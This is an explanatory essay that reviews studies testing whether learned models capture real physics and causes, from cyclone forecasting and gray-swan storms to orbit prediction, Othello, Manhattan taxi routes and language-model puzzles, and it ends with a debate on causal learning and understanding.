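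Tropical cyclones are a harder test. Over 2023 and 2024, the average error in WeatherNext Cyclones' five-day forecast of a storm's position was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The ensemble's error reached 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the learned model gave roughly 30 hours' more warning at the same accuracy. The learned model also forecast wind strength better than a specialised American cyclone model with a much finer grid. It had trained on the gridded record, which underestimates peak winds, and on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones.

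Those are the developer's own results, although Alet and colleagues finalized the design before testing it. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, tested a related Google DeepMind model, FGN, on cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's observed positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak.

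Chalumeau and colleagues also checked whether FGN's cyclones combined wind and pressure realistically, since stronger cyclones have faster winds and lower central pressure. FGN's training scores each variable at each location separately, so it doesn't directly reward getting the combination right. After correcting for FGN's storms being too weak overall, they found that the relationship matched the one in ECMWF's analyses. FGN had evidently learned this relationship, but it could have done so from past storms, so a storm unlike any in its training data would be a better test of whether it has learned physics.

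### Storms stronger than any in the record

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created such a test by deleting part of the record. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from past observations. They trained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015, excluding every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the samples, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa.

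A model trained on the full record forecast these storms fairly well, and so did one whose training data lacked a random quarter of the samples but kept the strong cyclones. The model trained without strong cyclones failed. When it started from a still-weak storm, the forecast strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast weakening. Its forecasts of global weather and cyclone tracks were about as good as the other models', so ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem.

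When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific, the model did much better there. It forecast that every storm they tested in that basin would intensify, many to pressures well below 970 hPa. The model could therefore apply what it had learned about cyclones in one ocean to another. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* looks at a similar question for the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024.

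All the training sets still included strong storms from outside the tropics. Some had pressure as low as that of strong tropical cyclones, but they didn't help the model forecast those cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the storms' different causes. Tropical cyclones get their energy mainly from condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types of storm.

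The researchers also tested a physical law directly. Above the lowest layer of air, a tropical cyclone approximately satisfies

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V.

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure and r is the distance from the centre. The right side is the outward effect of the wind speed V, where f accounts for the Earth's rotation. Storms in ERA5 obey this equation, but FourCastNet's forecast storms didn't within about 200 km of the centre, even in the version trained on the full record. A model can therefore forecast a cyclone's strength fairly well without reproducing the balance of forces inside it. The missing balance also can't be the only reason the other version failed.

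Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, but they expect other learned models to have the same weakness because those models are trained in similar ways. FGN's success on the 2025 storms doesn't show whether it shares the weakness, because its training data still included strong cyclones. Learned models can also struggle when a storm of ordinary strength behaves in a rare way. Pangu-Weather, another learned model, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020–2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on sudden turns, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

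Developers can add some physics by hand. ECMWF put physical constraints into a later version of AIFS, which substantially improved its forecasts of rain and snow.

### Disturbing the simulated atmosphere

Another way to test a model is to change its starting state and see whether the forecast responds as the atmosphere would. Sun and colleagues cite experiments by Hakim and Masanam, in which learned weather models correctly predicted the response to local disturbances that looked quite unlike anything in the training data. This is better evidence of learned physics than a good average score, because the models couldn't have reproduced a similar case from training.

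Meteorologists can also use such changes to explore storms that never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) found small changes to the atmosphere before Hurricane Fiona of 2022 that would give it a track like Hurricane Sandy's, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. No observation can confirm this result, so anyone planning for such a storm has to trust that the model responds correctly to the changes.

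Learned models respond much less realistically to very small disturbances. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared them with physics-based models, in which tiny disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and the smallest grew fastest. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. In the learned models, disturbances of all sizes grew at the same slower rate.

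The same researchers also trained networks to predict the past by swapping the inputs and outputs. On ERA5, a network's predictions were useful up to 9.1 days into the future and 6.5 days into the past. Running physical equations backwards fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing wipe out small differences as time goes forward, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly. Predictions based on correlations avoid this problem. A sailor can use a falling barometer to predict a storm, and can also guess from a storm that the barometer fell earlier.

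Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this explanation on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, behaved like the learned weather models. Networks trained on the full data reproduced something like the butterfly effect and failed to predict the past, as they should, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

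Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its one-hour version responded to small disturbances more realistically than its 24-hour version, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Part of that difference may come from feeding the forecast back into the network 24 times as often. Still, the experiments suggest that learned models forecast well partly because they learn the usual effect of small processes without reproducing how those processes amplify errors. Shmueli's simplified formulas also predicted better by leaving out something real.

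### Orbits without gravity

It is difficult to say exactly what a network should have learned about the atmosphere. It is easier with planets, because one short law describes the force that keeps them in orbit:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network could pick up this law by predicting orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems, each given as a sequence of positions.

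The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Their squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay put.

The researchers then trained the network further on a small set of examples with the forces included. It predicted forces poorly in new cases. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted its predictions, and repeated this for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas. One was

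F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the formula search could work.

The strange formulas probably shouldn't be taken as laws that the network uses internally, since a program that has to fit a short formula to erratic predictions will produce something strange. The results still show that the network didn't apply one consistent law.

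The network may not have needed to learn about gravitational force to predict the orbits. The planets in the simulation didn't affect each other, so each moved in an ellipse, and the astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict such orbits without knowing about that force. It is also almost impossible to infer a light planet's mass from its orbit, although the force on the planet depends on its mass. To deal with this, Vafa and colleagues trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, gave it two known outputs from each system, and had it predict the rest. It still didn't recover Newton's law, so the lack of information about mass doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

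Researchers also studied networks trained on moves from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs. The networks almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves.

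The models still learned things that were useful for other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict Othello moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained on that task from scratch. It had learned a lot about the board from predicting moves, even if it didn't represent the whole board accurately.

### Detours in Manhattan

An earlier study shows what can happen when a network with partial knowledge encounters something unexpected. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between the start and end points of New York taxi rides, wrote them as directions such as "east" and "north", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The networks never saw a map, but one trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

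If the network had learned the street map, it would have treated two routes to the same corner alike, because a driver with the same destination would have the same options from there. It did so only 10% of the time, while a network trained on random routes did so half the time. When the researchers drew a map from the first network's directions, they had to add impossible streets and flyovers. They also drew a map from correct directions with random mistakes added at the same rate as the network's errors, and this map was much closer to the real one.

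*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) notes that testing a network in this way depends on a sensitive threshold for how probable a direction must be before it counts as one the network allows. But Vafa and colleagues also ran a more practical test without this threshold. They sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, as if the driver had met a detour. The table shows how often the network still completed a valid route.

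| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on shortest routes with varying traffic | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes had about 40 steps on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of routes of that length would have no detour, which is close to the 69% that the first network completed. The network therefore seems to have failed on most routes that had even one detour.

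The network trained on random routes was much more robust. It had more data, but the variety of its routes probably mattered more than the amount of data or the network's size. The network trained with varying traffic was the same size and had over ten times as many routes as the first network, yet it did worst. Someone who only takes the shortest route rarely sees what happens after a wrong turn. Random driving is closer to an experiment because the choice of turn doesn't depend on the destination. Even so, the map drawn from the random-route network's directions was incoherent.

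### Tests on general-purpose models

These were mostly small networks trained only on orbits, moves or directions. General-purpose language models are also trained on physics textbooks and descriptions of Manhattan, so the results may not apply to them.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The models were also tested on different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, where a model should accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 scored only 21% on this test, and no other model came close to a perfect score.

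In the 2025 study, the researchers gave a small version of the orbit test to three reasoning models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, along with the size of the force at ten of those positions, and had to predict it at the rest. The predictions were mostly poor.

The prompt labeled the forces only as "outcomes", so the models couldn't simply recite Newton's law, which they had surely read many times. Within one solar system the masses don't change, so the force multiplied by the squared distance is always the same. Anyone who noticed this could have filled in all the missing values from a single example. The models apparently either didn't notice it or couldn't carry out hundreds of calculations reliably. The test doesn't show which, and it is weak evidence about models released since.

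Neither test includes direct questions about causes, and the answers to such questions can be hard to interpret. If a language model answers that a barometer doesn't cause storms, it may be reasoning about causes or repeating one of the many texts that say so. The invented town would make a better test, especially with new names and numbers each time. The model would receive the causal graph and the probabilities, and would have to say how often a long winter follows when someone floodlights the burrow. The correct answer is 50%, and an answer of 62% would mean that the model had confused seeing a shadow with making one. But a correct answer would show only that the model can use a causal graph it is given, not that it has learned the right causes from its training data.

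### Would a larger model work out the causes?

Some AI safety researchers argue that training on a fixed collection of data may leave a model confused about causes, however large the model becomes. Suppose people who wear shorts also tend to buy ice cream, but only in sunny places, and the data don't record sunshine. A model that can't tell the places apart will make the same kind of mistake as the program trained on the mixed records of the mountain and coastal towns, even if the data include the place where people will use it. The researchers worry most about using a predictor to make decisions, since someone might then hand out shorts in the hope of selling more ice cream.

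One reply is that text, unlike a record of shorts and ice cream, includes reports of experiments, explanations of causes and warnings about confusing correlation with causation. People also learn most of their science from others' accounts rather than from running experiments. Text also contains clues about where it came from, so a model may be able to work out the missing label. The researchers who made the original argument accept that a model will learn to imitate discussions of causes, but doubt that it will reliably apply the ideas in them to unfamiliar situations. The results on the seating puzzles partly support this doubt, although the puzzles test logic rather than causes and the models are old.

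A second reply is that larger models can find more compact descriptions of their data, and the true causes might give the most compact description because they explain many correlations at once. A model would then drop its misleading rules as it grew.

The invented town shows that this depends on what the data include. In the true explanation of the town's record, a hidden weather pattern affects both the shadow and the winter. This explanation requires five probabilities, one for the pattern, two for the shadow and two for the winter. The false explanation, that shadows affect winters, requires only three and fits the record equally well, so compression would favour it.

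The result changes if the record also includes frozen ponds, bird migrations and other signs of the weather pattern. With ten yes-or-no signs that all depend on the pattern, the hidden-cause explanation needs 21 probabilities, while a table covering every combination of signs needs 1,023. A model could discover the pattern even if no one had recorded it. So the compression argument is stronger for large, varied collections of data, such as the text used to train language models, than for narrow ones like taxi routes.

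The two sides also disagree about what discovering a hidden cause makes possible. Gregor Mendel worked out that pea plants inherit discrete factors long before anyone had seen a gene. One critic cited this as an example of inferring something absent from the data, but conceded that Mendel couldn't have edited those factors. The other side replied that Mendel's data came from experiments, since he had bred the plants himself. Its argument applies only to learning from fixed data, so it is weaker for current language models, which developers also train by trial and error on tasks. It isn't clear how much this training teaches the models about causes outside those tasks.

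### Does a world model amount to understanding?

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) argues that even if a network did learn the street map or the law of gravity, this wouldn't be enough for human-like understanding. The paper defines a world model as an internal representation that keeps track of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. It argues that having a world model doesn't establish that an AI system understands anything, but it doesn't claim that AI systems can't understand.

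Their clearest example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input, and one domino elsewhere never falls. A world model could trace this to the neighbouring dominoes, which didn't fall either, and then to their neighbours. But the best explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't a fact about any particular domino.

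Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematics. A reader can check that every step of a proof follows from the last without seeing why the author chose those steps, and many mathematicians would say that the reader hasn't understood the proof. In physics, someone may picture electrons jumping between the orbits of Niels Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they hold that this person doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

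Gupta and Pruthi argue that if a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states, the term would cover so much that it would explain little and be hard to test. This argument has some force, but even without that fact, a model that tracked every domino correctly could predict what would happen if someone removed one or started with 642 instead. The networks trained on orbits and taxi routes couldn't reliably answer comparable questions about forces and detours.
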